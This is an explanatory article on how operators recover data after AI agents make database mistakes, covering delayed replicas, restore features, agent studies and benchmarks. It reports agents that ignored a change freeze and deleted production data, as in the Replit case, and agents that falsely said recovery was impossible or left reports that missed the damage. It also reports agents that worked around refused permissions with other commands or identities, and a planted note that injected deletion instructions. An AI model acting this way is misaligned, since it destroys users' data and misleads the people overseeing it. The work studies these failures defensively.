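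Neon can also restore the live database to an earlier moment. It creates a branch at that moment, connects the database server to it and gives it the original's name. Applications briefly lose their connections but don't need a new address. According to Neon's *Instant restore*, the state before the restore remains available as a backup branch, so an operator who picks the wrong moment can undo the restore, and the orders placed after the mistake can still be merged in.

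| Service | How far back | Where the restored data goes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon RDS | Up to 35 days | A new server |
| Google Cloud SQL | Up to 7 days, or 35 on the Enterprise Plus edition | A new server |
| Railway | About 4 weeks | A new service |
| Databricks Lakebase | 2 to 30 days, 7 by default | A new branch |
| Neon | 6 hours on the free plan; 1 day by default on paid plans, up to 7 or 30 | The live database, with its previous state in a backup branch |
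| Supabase | Up to 28 days, for an extra fee | The live database, which is unavailable during the restore |

The row on Supabase comes from Neon, a competitor.

Point-in-time recovery isn't always on. Google Cloud's *Configure point-in-time recovery (PITR)* says that Cloud SQL enables it by default for Enterprise edition databases that customers create on its website. Anyone using the command line, Terraform or the API has to request it. Agents mostly use those routes, so a database that an agent sets up may lack it. On Railway, customers have to turn it on, and they can restore only to times after the next base backup. A restored database there doesn't archive its log until someone turns recovery on again, so a second mistake soon after the first would be harder to undo.

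An agent can also shorten the recovery window. Neon charges $0.20 a month for each gigabyte of history, and Neon's *History window* explains that setting the window to zero minimizes this cost but disables instant restore. The setting applies to every branch in the project and can be changed through the API. An agent told to reduce the bill could remove the history in a single request, days before anyone needs it.

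## What does a delayed replica buy, and when is the delay too short?

Copying an old backup to a new server before replay starts can take up much of the time in a point-in-time recovery. A delayed replica avoids this step because it is already a complete, running database, kept a fixed number of hours behind the primary. Like soft delete, it leaves time to undo a mistake, but it delays every change, not only deletions.

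A delayed replica receives and stores the primary's change log right away but waits before applying it. With an eight-hour delay, a `DELETE FROM orders` that commits at 12:00 takes effect on the replica at 20:00. At noon the replica holds the data as it was at 04:00 and the log of every change since then, so an operator can recover the orders as they were at 11:59.

PostgreSQL's *Replication* explains that a delayed replica postpones only commits. The replica compares the commit time recorded by the primary with its own clock and applies the commit once the difference reaches the delay. The transaction's row changes stay invisible until the commit is applied, as on an ordinary replica.

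The main settings, according to the PostgreSQL manual, postgresqlco.nf's *recovery_min_apply_delay*, MySQL's *Delayed Replication* and MongoDB's *Delayed Replica Set Members*, are:

| Database | Setting | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | `recovery_min_apply_delay` | 0 by default, about 24.8 days at most |
| MySQL | `SOURCE_DELAY`, in seconds | 0 by default; the manual gives one week as an example |
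| MongoDB | `secondaryDelaySecs` | Must be shorter than the period its change log (the oplog) covers |

Hosting companies may set a lower maximum delay. Amazon RDS allows PostgreSQL replicas a delay of up to 24 hours, according to AWS's *Configuring delayed replication with RDS for PostgreSQL*.

A delayed replica should not take part in confirming commits. If an administrator makes it a synchronous replica under `remote_apply`, every commit has to wait out the delay. With an eight-hour delay, a customer would wait eight hours for an order to go through. MongoDB similarly advises against giving delayed members a vote.

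### Getting the orders back

On PostgreSQL, a rescue goes roughly like this:

1. Pause replay on the delayed replica with `pg_wal_replay_pause()`, before 20:00.
2. Find the time or log position of the deletion in the primary's records.
3. Set a recovery target just before it, and set the delay to zero.
4. Restart the replica and make sure replay is running. It applies the waiting log at full speed and stops at the target.
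5. Count the orders and copy the missing ones into the live database.
6. Remove the target, put the delay back and restart. The replica gradually falls eight hours behind again.

Pausing comes first because it keeps the replica from applying the deletion while people investigate. It also makes step 3 safer. On RDS, a change to the delay can take effect immediately, but a new recovery target needs a restart. If an operator sets the delay to zero on a replica that isn't paused, the replica may replay the whole waiting log, including the deletion, before the new target takes effect.

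MySQL's procedure is similar. AWS's *Configuring delayed replication with MySQL* tells operators to stop replication, restart it set to stop just before the mistake, and then promote the replica. Promotion is quicker than copying rows back but, like a full rollback, discards the work done after the mistake.

### GitLab's deleted label

In October 2018 a GitLab.com user deleted a label from one of GitLab's own projects. Labels sort issues and merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests), and the deletion also removed the label's links to them. No AI agent was involved. GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) describes the recovery.

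The engineers had a replica with an eight-hour delay. They paused it, set a target time shortly before the deletion and let it catch up to that time, which took 50 minutes. Then they exported the label and its links and imported them into the production database. They finished 90 minutes after starting work.

Restoring from the archive would have started with about five hours of copying, because the base backup was roughly two terabytes. The server would then have had to replay up to 24 hours of log. If the 50 minutes covered nearly eight hours of log, replaying a full day's log would have taken about two and a half hours, bringing the total to about seven and a half hours.

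GitLab's replica fetched its log from the archive rather than streaming it from the primary. This continuously tested the archive, since a damaged or missing segment would have stopped the replica. Because GitLab's backups had failed in 2017, this test may have been nearly as useful as the delay.

A delayed replica does not replace backups, so GitLab keeps separate ones for data center failures and for damage that nobody notices within the delay.

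### Choosing the delay

A delayed replica helps only if somebody pauses it in time:

time to notice the mistake + time to pause replay < *D*

Here *D* is the delay. The second term can be longer than expected. Linear closed its service about two hours after an engineer noticed the first strange notifications, but a replica with a one-hour delay would have applied the deletion 28 minutes after the engineer noticed them.

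Suppose people take two hours on average to notice a mistake, and the detection times follow an exponential distribution. This means that the chance of someone noticing in the next minute is always the same, however long the mistake has gone unnoticed. If pausing takes no time, then:

chance of missing the window = e^(−*D*/2), with *D* in hours

This comes to 61 percent for a one-hour delay and 2 percent for an eight-hour delay. If pausing takes half an hour, the figures rise to 78 and 2.4 percent.

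The exponential distribution is a generous assumption. A mistake just before a weekend may go unnoticed for more than 60 hours, far beyond the maximum delay on RDS, and some mistakes do their damage so slowly that nobody sees it for weeks. The third column below assumes that one mistake in ten is of this slow kind and takes 30 days on average to notice. The last column shows the replay time if somebody pauses the replica 20 minutes after the mistake and the server replays four hours of log per hour, the rate used earlier for the shop.

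| Delay | Missed, if all mistakes take 2 hours on average | Missed, if a tenth take 30 days on average | Replay needed to reach the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 61% | 65% | 10 min |
| 4 hours | 14% | 22% | 55 min |
| 8 hours | 2% | 12% | 1 h 55 min |
| 24 hours | 0.0006% | 10% | 5 h 55 min |
| 7 days | Practically 0% | 8% | About 42 h |

Going from one hour to eight makes a great difference in both cases. Going from eight hours to seven days catches few of the slow mistakes, but makes every rescue much slower, because the replica has more log to work through. At 24 hours it is already slower than the shop's average restore from daily base backups, which took 4 hours and 40 minutes. (The operator can shorten the wait by first copying out the orders that are already on the paused replica, and fetching the last day's orders afterwards.)

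Noticing mistakes sooner often takes fewer resources than lengthening the delay. For example, an alarm that goes off when the number of orders suddenly drops could also pause replay on the replica automatically. A false alarm would do little harm as long as somebody resumed replay before the waiting log filled the disk. A team could also pause replay before an agent starts a risky job and resume it once a person has checked the result.

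### Google Music's missing tracks

In a case that involved no AI agent, Google redesigned part of Google Music, which let people store songs on Google's servers and play them from anywhere. When users deleted songs, a pipeline removed the files so Google could keep its privacy promises. Google redesigned this pipeline, and nothing seemed wrong when the new version first ran on 6 February 2012.

On 6 March a user reported that some tracks were being skipped. The next day an engineer found that the pipeline had removed the audio reference for a track that nobody had meant to delete. By 8 March Google knew the pipeline had wrongly removed about 600,000 of these references, affecting 21,000 users. The first deletions had gone unnoticed for 29 days.

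The cause was a timing error between the pipeline's stages. The pipeline worked from short-lived copies of the data to avoid slowing the service, and each stage depended on earlier stages having finished. As the service grew, those stages took longer, and sometimes a later stage started before they were done. Most deletions were still correct, which helps explain why nobody noticed.

Google had backups of 436,223 tracks on tape in offsite storage. Trucks brought thousands of tapes to a data center, where technicians loaded them by hand. A contractor had left 1,862 tapes out of the first delivery, and 17 others were faulty. The Google Music team then spent two days on an unrelated failure. The tracks were available again on 13 March, just under seven days after the work began.

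The pipeline had deleted about 161,000 more tracks before Google could back them up. Most of these came from Google's own store, which still had the originals. For songs that users had uploaded, Google's servers prompted the software on the users' devices to upload the files again, which took more than a week.

Even PostgreSQL's longest possible delay, 24.8 days, would have run out before the user's report. A delay of two months would have kept the tracks, but it would also have kept every song that users had asked Google to delete. No single recovery target would have been right, because a replica stopped at 5 February would lack all the songs uploaded later, some of which the pipeline had also deleted. Google notes that after slow losses like this, each item may need restoring to a different moment.

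Google's remedies included an alarm for runaway deletions. Google suggests triggering it when the deletion rate across all users far exceeds its normal range, for example at ten times the 95th percentile. This would catch an agent that deletes ten million orders at once, but perhaps not one that deletes a few hundred a day.

Gmail regularly runs programs that check its data for inconsistencies, and its developers expect these checks to reveal such bugs within 24 hours. A replica's delay has to be longer than the interval between checks to guarantee that one runs before a mistake reaches the replica. If checks run once a day and a mistake happens at a random time, an eight-hour delay lasts until the next check in only a third of cases.

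### Exchange's seven-day copy

Microsoft has long recommended a delayed replica, which it calls a *lagged copy*, for its email server, Exchange. Its preferred layout has four copies of each mailbox database, one of them lagged. ITPro Today's *The underappreciated Exchange Replay Lag Manager* quotes Microsoft as recommending a lag of seven days. Microsoft's *Mailbox database copies in Exchange Server* gives a default of zero and a maximum of 14 days.

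A lagged copy is meant for recovering an earlier state after a fault such as logical corruption, according to Practical 365. But Microsoft also intends it to serve as a spare when hardware fails. Exchange's Replay Lag Manager therefore applies the waiting log early when disk space runs low, when the lagged copy has physical corruption that needs repair, or when fewer than three healthy copies have been available for more than 24 hours. Microsoft has turned this on by default since an update to Exchange 2016.

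This makes sense for a company that would rather lose a few messages than its mail service. In the beta-factor model, though, the lagged copy can't protect against independent failures and shared ones at the same time. If an agent deletes a department's mail on Monday and two disks fail on Tuesday, Exchange may apply the deletion to the lagged copy by Thursday instead of waiting until the following Monday.

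Stopping the replay at a chosen moment also takes manual work. Microsoft's *Activate a Lagged Mailbox Database Copy*, written for Exchange 2010, says that replaying everything is simple but stopping at a point in time is more difficult, because an administrator has to sort the log files by hand and run a repair tool. Anyone relying on a lagged copy should practise this before an accident.

### What gets around the delay

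The delay applies only to changes that arrive through the log. A request to the control plane to delete the replica takes effect immediately, so an agent with the right credentials can delete the primary and the delayed replica within seconds of each other. An agent asked to fix a replication lag alarm might also remove the protection by setting the delay to zero, which looks like a successful repair. In MySQL, `RESET REPLICA` sets the delay to zero as a side effect.

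A major PostgreSQL upgrade on RDS has a similar effect, because AWS automatically terminates delayed replicas so that the upgrade can proceed. The customer has to create new ones afterwards. If an agent runs the upgrade and then makes a mistake before the customer creates a new replica, that replica will already contain the mistake.

Promoting a delayed replica ends the delay, just as it ends a pause, so a failover program that chooses that replica could complete a deletion that someone was about to undo. MongoDB prevents this by requiring delayed members to have priority 0, which makes them ineligible to become primary. PostgreSQL users have to exclude the delayed replica in their failover tool.

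The log waiting to be replayed takes up disk space. GitLab's figures imply about 92 gigabytes of log for the rescue, or at least 11 gigabytes per hour of delay. At that rate, a seven-day delay would need about 1.9 terabytes, nearly as much as the database itself. The log can also pile up on the primary. AWS warns that a delayed replica on RDS may stop receiving log after a restart until the delay has passed, and that the backlog can fill the primary's disk. This could cause an outage unless an administrator limits how much log the primary keeps for the replica.

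MongoDB's oplog has a size limit, so it covers a shorter period when the database is busy. A mass deletion adds an entry for each deleted document and might push out older entries that the delayed member still needs, in which case the member can't continue replicating. Delayed members are also of limited use when MongoDB spreads a database over several groups of servers and moves data between them, because a copy from before a move doesn't match the current arrangement.

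Changes to roles, the database's user accounts, also reach the delayed replica late, because PostgreSQL replicates roles and their passwords along with everything else. If an administrator revokes an agent's login on the primary, the agent can still use it to read data on the replica for another eight hours, unless a firewall blocks it. If an agent deletes the administrators' roles, those roles still work on the replica during the delay, but only with the old passwords. After a faulty migration, rows recovered from the replica may not fit the live tables until somebody reverses the structural changes.

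PostgreSQL's delay also has a gap of its own. One server can hold several databases, each in its own directory. Shin (2026), in *Add recovery boundary WAL record for database and tablespace commands*, proposed a fix for what happens after `DROP DATABASE`. The replica deletes the directory as soon as replay reaches that entry in the log, Shin explains, and only the change to the list of databases waits for the delay. (`DROP TABLE` doesn't have this problem, since the replica removes a table's files when it applies the commit.)

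Replay runs in order, so on a busy server the drop should still wait behind earlier delayed commits. If nothing else has committed for eight hours, the files could disappear at once. A recovery target given as a time can fail for a related reason. According to Shin, PostgreSQL checks the time only at the end of a transaction, so it may delete the directory before it stops.

Giving the target as a log position avoids this. AWS's *Using delayed read replicas for Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL disaster recovery* demonstrates recovering from a `DROP DATABASE` this way, using a replica with a 12-hour delay and a log position from about four minutes before the drop. But the only check before promoting the replica is that the database's name is still listed, and the name can remain after the files are gone. Connecting to the database and counting some rows is a better test. In November 2026, Shin's fix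 was still awaiting review and was planned for version 20.

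## What decides the lasting damage when an agent errs in a database?

Snapshots, archived logs and delayed replicas only help if somebody set them up before the mistake, though a few databases also keep a way back by default. Kaya and colleagues tried to find out what matters most for the lasting damage: the AI model, the permissions it has, or the database software. They compared how much data stayed lost after the same mistakes and tasks on different databases. (The team develops a database tool and offers a commercial product too, but says it has no commercial relationship with the makers of the databases or models in the study.)

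### Scripted mistakes on four databases

In the first part of the study, scripts rather than an AI model ran a fixed list of 22 typical mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB (an offshoot of MySQL) and SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one file. The list included dropping a table, deleting or changing rows in bulk, running a cleanup meant for staging on production, and creating a new administrator account. Some mistakes were impossible on some databases. After each mistake, a script tried to recover the data with whatever recovery features the database offered.

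To detect losses, the team marked every fiftieth row of the production data as protected. A mistake counted as a permanent loss if any marked row was still missing or wrongly altered after the recovery attempt.

| Database | Mistakes with permanent loss, no preparation | Mistakes with permanent loss, minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
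| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

Most of the mistakes that caused no loss either changed only permissions or were rolled back by the script. One of these rollbacks explains why MySQL and MariaDB have one more loss than PostgreSQL. The script opened a transaction, dropped the orders table and rolled the transaction back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB commit automatically before a `DROP TABLE`, so the rollback had no effect there.

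Only that mistake had different outcomes on different databases, though Kaya and colleagues had expected at least 30 percent of the mistakes to do so. Without preparation, none of the four databases can undo a committed mistake.

MySQL might recover more data on a real server that still has its complete change log since installation. The test scripts loaded the data with logging turned off and emptied the log before each run.

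The minimum backups used the vendors' documented tools: a base backup with archived log for PostgreSQL, an export plus the binary log for MySQL and MariaDB, and a copy of the file for SQLite. The zeros in the last column show that these methods work when followed correctly. The test couldn't measure how often backups work in practice, because the scripts made each backup right after loading the data, and no customer changed anything before the mistake. In normal use, restoring SQLite's file copy would lose everything written since it was made. The test also couldn't reveal a backup job that fails unnoticed, as GitLab's exports did.

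Recovery left one thing behind on MySQL and MariaDB. One mistake created a *superuser*, an account with every permission, and it still existed after the restore. The export contained only the application's databases, and these systems keep their accounts elsewhere. PostgreSQL's method restores accounts along with everything else, so the superuser disappeared. After a restore on MySQL or MariaDB, an operator should therefore check the list of accounts separately. (The team didn't test an export of the whole server, which would include the accounts.)

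### Agents on nine databases

In the second part, six small open models worked on tasks across 9,468 trials and made their own mistakes. The four main models have 8 to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The largest commercial models are thought to have many more. Each agent had up to 15 turns to run database statements, list the tables and submit a final report.

Four of the twelve core tasks were routine, such as marking order 42 as shipped. The other eight, such as freeing disk space, cleaning up staging, or repairing a revenue report that kept failing, contained a hazard that the instructions didn't mention. Each task had three wordings, and each of four models ran each wording three times, giving 432 trials per database for each set of permissions.

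MariaDB was not among the nine main databases. The six new ones were Cassandra, ClickHouse (for analyzing large data sets), MongoDB, Valkey (which keeps its data in memory), Kafka and OpenSearch (for searching text). Each ran with its standard settings and no separate backup, usually under an administrator's account. A marked row counted as permanently lost only if the database's own undo functions couldn't restore it.

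| Database | Trials with marked rows lost | Still lost after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 62 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| ClickHouse | 68 of 432 | 17 of 431 |
| MongoDB | 30 of 432 | 30 of 432 |
| OpenSearch | 47 of 432 | 47 of 432 |
| Kafka | 49 of 432 | 49 of 432 |
| Valkey | 57 of 432 | 57 of 432 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 of 432 | 59 of 432 |
| MySQL | 66 of 432 | 66 of 432 |
| SQLite | 67 of 432 | 67 of 432 |

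Cassandra and ClickHouse had less lasting damage than the other databases because they have an undo function that works by default. The agents were no more careful on these two, and ClickHouse had the most losses before recovery.

Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and an operator can restore the data from it. All 62 losses came from commands that trigger such a snapshot. Cassandra takes no snapshot before ordinary row deletions and updates. In the trials with restricted permissions, an agent damaged marked rows with an UPDATE, and those rows stayed lost. The snapshots are also on the same server as the data, so deleting the server's volume would destroy both.

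ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds, and the command `UNDROP TABLE` restores it. It has no such command for emptied tables or deleted rows, which is why 17 trials kept their losses. (The team left out one further trial because it couldn't reproduce the result exactly, but that trial had lost data too.)

The researchers tried `UNDROP TABLE` within seconds of the mistake. An eight-minute window gives a person little time to notice a missing table. Resend's staff noticed their dropped tables soon enough for such a window, but Linear's engineer took 32 minutes to notice anything. If people take two hours on average to notice, as in the earlier example of delayed replicas, that example's formula gives a 94 percent chance of missing the window.

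### A backup table beside the data

The last column adds up to 392 trials with permanent loss. In 215 of them, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table and left the original unharmed. The copy, `orders_backup`, was in the same database as the original.

In 154 of these trials, the task was to tidy up production. The instructions listed the tables the application used and told the agent to remove everything else, but the list left out the backup. An agent that dropped the backup was following the instructions, and a new employee might have done the same. In the other 61, the task was to free disk space, and the agents themselves picked the backup to delete.

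Kaya and colleagues decided beforehand to count these as losses, since an operator may rely on the backup. This is reasonable, but it makes the totals a poor measure of how often agents destroyed the only copy of something. Counting only original rows leaves 177 trials with losses, or 4.6 percent of those run with standard settings.

Valkey accounts for 48 of the 177, more than any other database. It divides its data into numbered databases, and every connection starts in number 0. The researchers had put production in number 0 and staging in number 1, and told the agents so. In 38 trials, an agent working on staging issued a command to erase everything without first switching to number 1. In 23 of these, the command erased only the current database, so production would have survived under another number. In the other 15, it erased every database, so moving production to another number would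 not have helped.

### What least privilege prevented

*Least privilege* means giving an account only the permissions its work requires. Kaya and colleagues repeated the trials with restricted accounts, following the vendors' advice where there was any. On most databases, these accounts could add, change and delete records but could not drop tables or use special commands such as TRUNCATE to empty them. The number of trials that permanently lost original rows changed as follows:

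| Database | Standard settings | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 48 | 0 |
| MySQL | 31 | 29 |
| SQLite | 27 | Not tested, as it has no user accounts |
| PostgreSQL | 21 | 21 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 15 |
| Kafka | 14 | 0 |
| OpenSearch | 14 | 13 |
| MongoDB | 5 | 1 |
| Cassandra | 0 | 1 |

Least privilege worked on Valkey and Kafka because most losses there came from commands that the restricted accounts could not use. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, it mainly protected the backup table. Permanent losses, including losses of that table, fell from 59 trials to 22 on PostgreSQL and from 66 to 30 on MySQL. The original rows were hardly safer, because agents could still delete them with an ordinary DELETE.

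Some agents switched to DELETE after the database refused a broader command. In the disk-space task, this happened in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. After a refusal, agents also sometimes tried other identities.

Many of the remaining losses on these databases started with a support note planted by the researchers, not with the agent's own mistake. The note told automated assistants to delete all cancelled orders, and it led to 11 of the 21 PostgreSQL losses with standard settings and 10 of the 31 on MySQL. A database can't distinguish such a deletion from one the user wanted, because both arrive as the same statement from the same account.

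The shop's `DELETE FROM orders` would therefore still run under a typical restricted account. An administrator can withhold DELETE on important tables. PostgreSQL and MySQL can also limit updates to certain columns, so an agent could mark orders as hidden without being able to remove them or change their prices. The agent might still hide every order by mistake, but this soft delete would leave the rows in the database.

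The scripted part of the study also compared least privilege with a *denylist*, a filter that rejects statements containing dangerous patterns. Each case below is one mistake on PostgreSQL, MySQL or MariaDB that caused permanent loss when no safeguard was in place.

| Kind of mistake | Cases | Stopped by least privilege | Stopped by the stricter denylist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 12 | 12 |
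| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Running a staging cleanup on production | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wording a command to get past the filter | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The denylist did well partly because the same people wrote both the denylist and the list of mistakes in the same week. The row on staging cleanups is more informative. The command was a normal deletion that the account was allowed to make, but it ran in the wrong place, so it triggered neither safeguard.

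Restricting permissions only slightly reduced the models' success rate on routine tasks, on the databases where they could do those tasks at all. The largest drop was nine percentage points, on Cassandra.

### The agent's account of the damage

To restore data, an operator first has to know what is missing, and the agent may not report it. The main models caused damage of some kind in 739 trials. In 149 of them, or one in five, the agent left no usable account of the damage. In 123 of these, the agent never submitted a report, nearly always because it ran out of turns. In at least 26 trials, the agent wrote a report that missed or denied the change.

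These figures are minimums because the researchers read only the 49 reports flagged by a program that checked whether each report named the damaged table. They found that 23 of the 49 were accurate after all.

An agent's wrong report can also discourage people from trying a recovery that would work. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business community for software founders, although SaaStr's founder had declared a change freeze. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback function restored the data. Kaya and colleagues recommend comparing the database's state before and after the agent's work instead of relying on its report.

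### Does the model or the database matter more?

With standard settings, the share of trials with permanent loss ranged from 0 to 15.5 percent across the nine databases and from 3.0 to 16.8 percent across the four main models. The ranges are about equally wide, so the study gives no clear reason to think the choice of database matters more than the choice of model.

The researchers had predicted that attempts to do damage, successful or not, would vary more between databases than between models. On their original measure, the variation between databases was 4.1 times as large. But that measure also counted deletions the user had asked for, and it missed some destructive commands on Valkey, OpenSearch and MongoDB. When the researchers corrected it for Valkey and OpenSearch and excluded the routine tasks, the ratio fell to 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 0.9 to 5.2, which is compatible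 with no difference.

Losses also varied between databases partly because the models could use some better than others. With standard settings, they completed only 8 percent of the routine tasks on Kafka, 22 percent on MongoDB and 26 percent on Valkey, against 94 percent on PostgreSQL. The models' difficulty with MongoDB probably helps explain its low losses. Their difficulty with Valkey did little to limit losses there, because a command that erases everything is short and requires no knowledge of the data.

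The researchers registered their hypotheses and decision rules before running the trials, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. Three of the seven hypotheses met their rules, two of them largely because of how they had designed the comparison. The researchers added the recovery tests on Cassandra and ClickHouse and the separate count of original rows after seeing the first figures, and some of the strongest results come from these analyses. The Cassandra result is still convincing because it follows from a documented function that either restores the table or doesn't, but the exact percentages deserve less trust.

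The percentages are less precise than they look, because the 432 trials per database came from only twelve tasks, and repetitions of a task nearly always ended the same way. MySQL's loss rate of 15 percent would have an uncertainty range of 12 to 19 percent if all the trials were independent, but allowing for the repeated tasks widens the range to 7 to 25 percent. The researchers also chose tasks with hazards in them, so none of these rates can be used to predict how often an agent would lose data in ordinary work.

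Marking every fiftieth row detects mass deletions well but not small ones. An agent that deletes ten random rows has an 82 percent chance (0.98^10) of missing every marked row. In the task about the failing revenue report, 19 of 612 trials deleted production orders without touching a marked row, so those trials didn't count as losses.

Each database ran on a single server with no replicas, so the study measures what an operator can undo on one machine but not how far a mistake spreads. It also leaves out deletions made through the control plane, such as the one at PocketOS, which database permissions cannot prevent.

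### Do stronger models do better?

The results give little reason to expect that stronger models will avoid these mistakes. In a smaller set of trials, models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters caused permanent loss at almost the same rate, between 11 and 13 percent, though the largest uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. On OpenSearch, the two much more capable models lost marked rows in 27 percent of the hazardous tasks, and the other two did so in 6 percent. With only two models in each group, this difference could be a coincidence.

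Researchers have tested larger models on related tasks, but they measured harmful actions rather than what remained lost after a recovery. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in isolated copies of software projects. It counted a run as harmful if the model deleted data, exposed secrets, loosened permissions or did something similar. Excluding runs in which the model made no progress, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of harmful runs, at 54.7 percent, while GPT-5.4 had a rate of 63.9 percent. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the rate fell only from 78.6 percent for the model with 9 billion parameters to 73.4 percent for the one with 397 billion.

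Many of those tasks contained planted instructions, but in the 186 tasks that had no attacker and only offered a risky shortcut, the rate was 60 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 61 percent for GPT-5.4. Hu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3.2 did harm more often than the older DeepSeek-V3, although it failed at fewer tasks. They suggest that a model has more opportunities to do damage when it gets further in a task.

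Agents also had trouble working safely in *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test closer to database administration that set up 106 faults in running PostgreSQL systems. Eight automated systems, two of them database agents built on GPT-5.5, fixed the fault in 19.6 percent of runs and fixed it while meeting the safety requirements in 12.4 percent. The best system did both in 17.9 percent of runs, and a human administrator in 93.4 percent. These figures can't be compared directly with the loss rates above, because a failed repair doesn't necessarily destroy data.

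The best evidence on specific causes comes from Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and gave the same tasks to five models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families. Nearly every rebuild had a control version without the hazard that the report blamed. The models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the hazard and in at most 1 percent without it. In rebuilds of incidents where the agent had acted on the wrong target, as Grigorev's did, the rates for all five models were between 17 and 21 percent.

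In the rebuild of the Replit case, the agent had to fix a bug in a project whose tests used the production database, as Travis CI's once did by accident. In about half of the sessions, running the tests to check the fix deleted 1,206 production records. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the production records stayed intact in all 15 sessions.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, caused harm in 12 percent of runs on 63 of the rebuilds, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the other five models on the same rebuilds. Wang and colleagues rebuilt only situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, in real use or in tests, so these rates overstate the risk in everyday work. But the improvement suggests that the choice of model matters.

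The program that runs the model may matter even more. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined four coding agents with five models in 10,000 runs of harmless requests, and found unauthorized actions, such as deleting extra files or copying passwords, in 19.5 percent of runs. The coding agent explained 56 percent of the variation in this rate between combinations and the model explained 21 percent, with the rest depending on how the two worked together. The researchers deliberately favoured situations that had already caused trouble, so the overall rate is higher than a random sample would give.

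Hu and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they ran their 13 models in three programs, where the average rate of harm stayed between 68 and 71 percent. The programs were a plain hand-written loop, LangGraph (a toolkit for building agents) and the coding agent Pi. Qu and colleagues compared four other coding agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The two studies also counted different things as harm, and either difference may explain the gap between their results. Kaya and colleagues used the same plain loop for every trial, so their comparison of models and databases doesn't test the program's effect.

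## Can an agent's own undo reach copies outside its sandbox?

Many coding agents have their own undo function, usually called rewind. It returns a session to a *checkpoint*, a saved state of the conversation and the files the agent has edited. These agents often work in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files and programs their commands can affect. A company's database or cloud account is outside the sandbox.

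According to Anthropic, Claude Code makes a checkpoint before each user prompt, and the user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

These snapshots cover only the files that Claude changes with its editing tools. If Claude deletes a file with `rm` or another shell command, rewind normally can't bring it back. Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit gives one exception, a file that an editing tool had already changed in the same conversation, since a saved copy then exists. Rewind would therefore have been little help to the developer whose Claude Code session used a script to delete 48,000 project files in September.

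GitHub's Copilot CLI, a competing agent, has a similar function:

| What changed | Claude Code's rewind | Copilot CLI's rewind |
|---|---|---|
| Files the agent edited | Restores them, except linked files and most edits by helper agents | Restores them, except files over 10 megabytes |
| Files changed by shell commands | Normally leaves them as they are | Unclear |
| More than 500 files in one turn | No such limit listed | Restores none of that turn's changes |
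| Databases and other outside services | Leaves them as they are | Leaves them as they are |

The entry is "unclear" because GitHub's documentation contradicts itself. The main description covers only files that Copilot changed and says later user edits stay in place, but a warning says that rewind restores the entire workspace, undoes manual edits and shell commands, and deletes newer files. It is safer to test rewind in a disposable folder before relying on it. The 500-file limit is also awkward, because people need an undo most after a large accidental deletion.

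Google's Gemini CLI has the same limitation as Claude Code. According to Google, its rewind feature reverts changes made by the agent's editing tools but not those made by shell commands.

### The rollback that Replit's agent ruled out

Replit's undo function reached further because Replit hosted its customers' programs and databases as well as the agent. It restored the SaaStr data in July 2025, although the agent had said this was impossible.

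Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, was trying out the agent and had declared a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent changes to production. The agent still ran commands that deleted the records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025), so the freeze can't have been a technical block. The agent later wrote that it had run unauthorized commands and panicked when its queries returned nothing.

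Replit's agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database, but on 18 July he posted, in a message reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". Replit's documentation already described a rollback as returning the program to an earlier checkpoint and reverting database changes too, according to a passage quoted by The Stack.

Lemkin told Fortune that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's statement and found that it was wrong. After a deletion, checking the platform's documentation or dashboard for recovery options is safer than asking the agent that caused the damage.

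Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying that this would prevent such deletions "categorically". Replit also improved its rollback and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, which would enforce a freeze.

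Separation protects better than rollback, because a rollback discards everything after the checkpoint. But separation works only if the agent can't get production credentials, and PocketOS's agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file.

### Recording the opposite action

An agent connected to another company's service can't count on a rollback like Replit's. But for some of the agent's requests, the *runtime*, the program that carries them out, can record a *compensating action*, which is an opposite request it can send later to undo the original.

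Suppose the shop asks an agent to update its discount codes. The agent creates a new code, and the shop's system assigns it number 81. The runtime records "delete code 81". If the user later asks to undo the work, the runtime sends that request, which deletes the code.

Then the agent deletes an old discount code, number 37. Undoing this means creating the code again, but the runtime saved only its number. To recreate the code, the runtime would have had to read and save the size of the discount, the expiry date and the products it applied to before sending the deletion.

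The runtime has to run the opposite actions in reverse order. Otherwise, for example, a foreign key could stop it from deleting a new customer whose orders still exist.

Some effects also remain after a successful compensation. If ten customers used code 81 before the runtime deleted it, they have still paid the lower price. A sent email cannot be unsent, so the shop can only send a correction.

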